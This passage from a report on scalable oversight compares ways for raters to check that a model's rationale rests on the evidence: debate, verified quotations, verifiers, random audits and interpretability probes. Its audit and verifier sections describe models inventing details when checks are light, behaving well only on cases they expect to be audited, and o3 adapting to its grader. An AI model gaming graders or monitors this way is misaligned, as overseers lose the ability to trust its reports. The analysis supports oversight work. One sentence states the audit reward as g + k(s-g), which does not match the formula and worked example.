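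*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested AI persuaders with no opponent. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, the models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. False claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. A rater who can't see the X-ray will usually have little confidence in their initial answer.

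### Answers with quotations attached

Having the model support its own answer with a quotation takes less effort than debate. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that writes an answer and its supporting quotation as one piece of text. Once a special syntax marks the start of the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact match with a retrieved document. The model therefore can't invent a quotation, and a rater can judge a few lines more quickly than a whole web page.

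The rater must trust that the document is reliable and that the rest of it doesn't change the meaning of the quoted lines. Selective quotation is harder to catch here than in debate, because no opponent will point out what was left out. Letting raters see the context helps. Parrish and colleagues did this by linking each snippet to its place in the story. Even so, some raters may credit a quotation without considering whether it supports the answer, as Miroyan and colleagues' results for irrelevant citations suggest.

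The model's quotations must also come from the evidence for the particular case. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to quote from their pre-training data, using sources such as Wikipedia, and found that the models became more truthful. That is useful for questions about general knowledge, but for a patient's X-ray, a verified textbook sentence about how fluid usually looks would only show that the prior is sound.

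For an image, the equivalent of a quotation is a crop. Software could confirm that a close-up of the angle between the diaphragm and the ribs comes from this patient's X-ray, and a rater could check whether the angle is blunted. Elasky and colleagues report that debaters in the earliest debate experiments similarly revealed information about an image to a judge who had limited access to it, and the judge classified images more accurately. But the rater would need to know what a blunted angle looks like, and a model could choose a crop that leaves out a fracture.

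### Checking one claim at a time

A developer can also split a rationale into separate claims and have another model check each one against the evidence, so the human rater needs to read only the list of results. Reading such a list improved people's accuracy in He and colleagues' study. Visual Fidelity checks claims this way for images, and BIRCH has the judge correct both answers before comparing them.

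This shifts trust from the model that wrote the rationale to the model that checks it. High average accuracy is not enough, because the verifier can still miss many false claims. Suppose 90% of claims are true, and the verifier approves all of them along with half of the false ones. It is right 95% of the time but misses half of the errors.

Errors of this kind are likely if the writer and the verifier share a prior. The claims that a model makes up are the typical ones, and a verifier with the same expectations will tend to approve them. Using a model from another company may help, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ. A developer should therefore test the verifier on pairs of images that differ in one decisive fact. Elasky and colleagues' results also suggest checking that the verifier is more accurate than the judge it is supposed to help.

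A verifier that checks only the claims in a rationale will also miss omissions. If the rationale never mentions the fracture, the verifier has no claim about it to reject. Asking a second model to list important findings before it reads the rationale would partly solve this and supply the missing counter-argument, but it would require another full examination of the image.

### Random audits

Raters who have the evidence and enough time could instead check a random sample of rationales. At 15 minutes per story, checking 1,000 rationales would take 250 hours, while checking 5% of them would take 12.5 hours. If an audit of 300 rationales finds no false claims, the share of rationales with false claims is probably below 1%.

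Audits can also correct the rewards used in training. In the earlier checking-rate calculation, the penalty for a false detail was fixed, so light checking left an incentive to invent. Scaling the correction to the audit rate removes that problem on average. Let $g$ be the grade from a blind rater, $s$ the grade a sighted rater would give, and $k$ the chance of an audit. The model receives

$$R = \begin{cases} g + \dfrac{s-g}{k} & \text{if a sighted rater audits the rationale} \\[4pt] g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

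Suppose a blind rater, who can't see the evidence, gives a rationale a score of $g$, and a sighted rater, who can, would give it $s$. If the developer audits a random one in $k$ rationales and sets the reward for those to $g + k(s-g)$, the average reward is $g + k \cdot (s-g)/k = s$, the same as if a sighted rater had graded everything. For example, if a blind rater gives a made-up rationale 8 out of 10, a sighted rater would give it 3, and the developer audits 5%, then the reward is 8 in nineteen cases out of twenty and −92 in the other, which averages 3.

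The drawback is noise. The standard deviation of the reward for this rationale is

$$|s-g|\sqrt{\frac{1-k}{k}} = 5 \times \sqrt{19} \approx 22$$

on a ten-point scale, so training would be slow and possibly unstable. Limiting extreme rewards, a common way to stabilise training, would bring back part of the incentive to invent. The correction must also apply to the audited rationale itself, and not just help to train a reward model that lacks the evidence.

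Audits require trust in the sighted raters and in the sampling. An auditor who is too rushed to look closely, or who expects the same typical findings as the model, will miss the same errors. The sample must also be unpredictable, because a model that could predict which cases would be audited might be careful only with those. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, o3 similarly adapted to what it believed about its grader.

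### Reading internal activity

None of these methods can detect an ungrounded rationale that happens to be accurate. Swap tests can, but they require running the model again. Reading the model's internal activity might detect one in a single run.

Interpretability tools are not ready to give evaluators access to the evidence. In *Mirage Probes*, the probes that used activations from a single run were only modestly better than chance. Anthropic's interpretability team says in its *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026 that it now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

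An evaluator who relied on such a tool would have to trust that it reads the model correctly, which is hard to check. Its translation into text could be plausible but wrong, as a rationale can, especially if the model that writes it fills gaps with its own prior expectations. It could also report that the model processed the X-ray but omit that the X-ray had no effect on the answer. And if developers used the readings as a reward, training could favour activity that the tool reports as grounded, whether or not it is, just as training on human ratings can favour text that looks grounded to raters.

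### Cost, access and failure

| Route | Cost | Access to the evidence | Measured benefit | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all the evidence | About 15 minutes per story, often far more | Complete | AI judges: 48% to 92.5% correct | Evidence too long or too technical |
| Debate with verified quotations | Two experts and a judge | A few per cent of the text, chosen by both sides | People: 60% to 88% correct | The honest side misses the key passage |
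| Consultancy with verified quotations | One expert and a judge with questions | Passages chosen by one side | People: 60% to 78% correct | The expert withholds the key passage |
| Debate about a hidden image | Two VLMs and a text-only judge | Descriptions only | 5.5 points better than always trusting the best debater | Both models make the same mistake |
| Quotation with the answer | A few lines to read | Lines chosen by the model | Snippets chosen by people added 4 to 10 points | Selective quotation |
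| Separate verifier | One check per claim | Indirect, through another model | People shown Visual Fidelity's results judged answers better | The verifier shares the writer's prior |
| Random audits | Full reading of a small share | Complete for that share | Calculated above, not measured | Noisy rewards, or predictable sampling |
| Internal activity | Access to the model's activations | None, but some view of how the model used it | Probes: 57–75% correct, chance about 50% | Wrong readings, or training against the tool |

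The benefits were measured on different tasks, so we can't use the table to rank the routes. Some routes also work better together. An automated verifier could grade every rationale, and a sighted rater could audit 5% of them to correct the verifier's grades. If the verifier's grade were usually within one point of the sighted rater's instead of within five, the standard deviation of the corrected reward would fall from about 22 to about 4. The audits would also show where the verifier and the writer make the same mistakes, which can't be detected from the two models' outputs alone.
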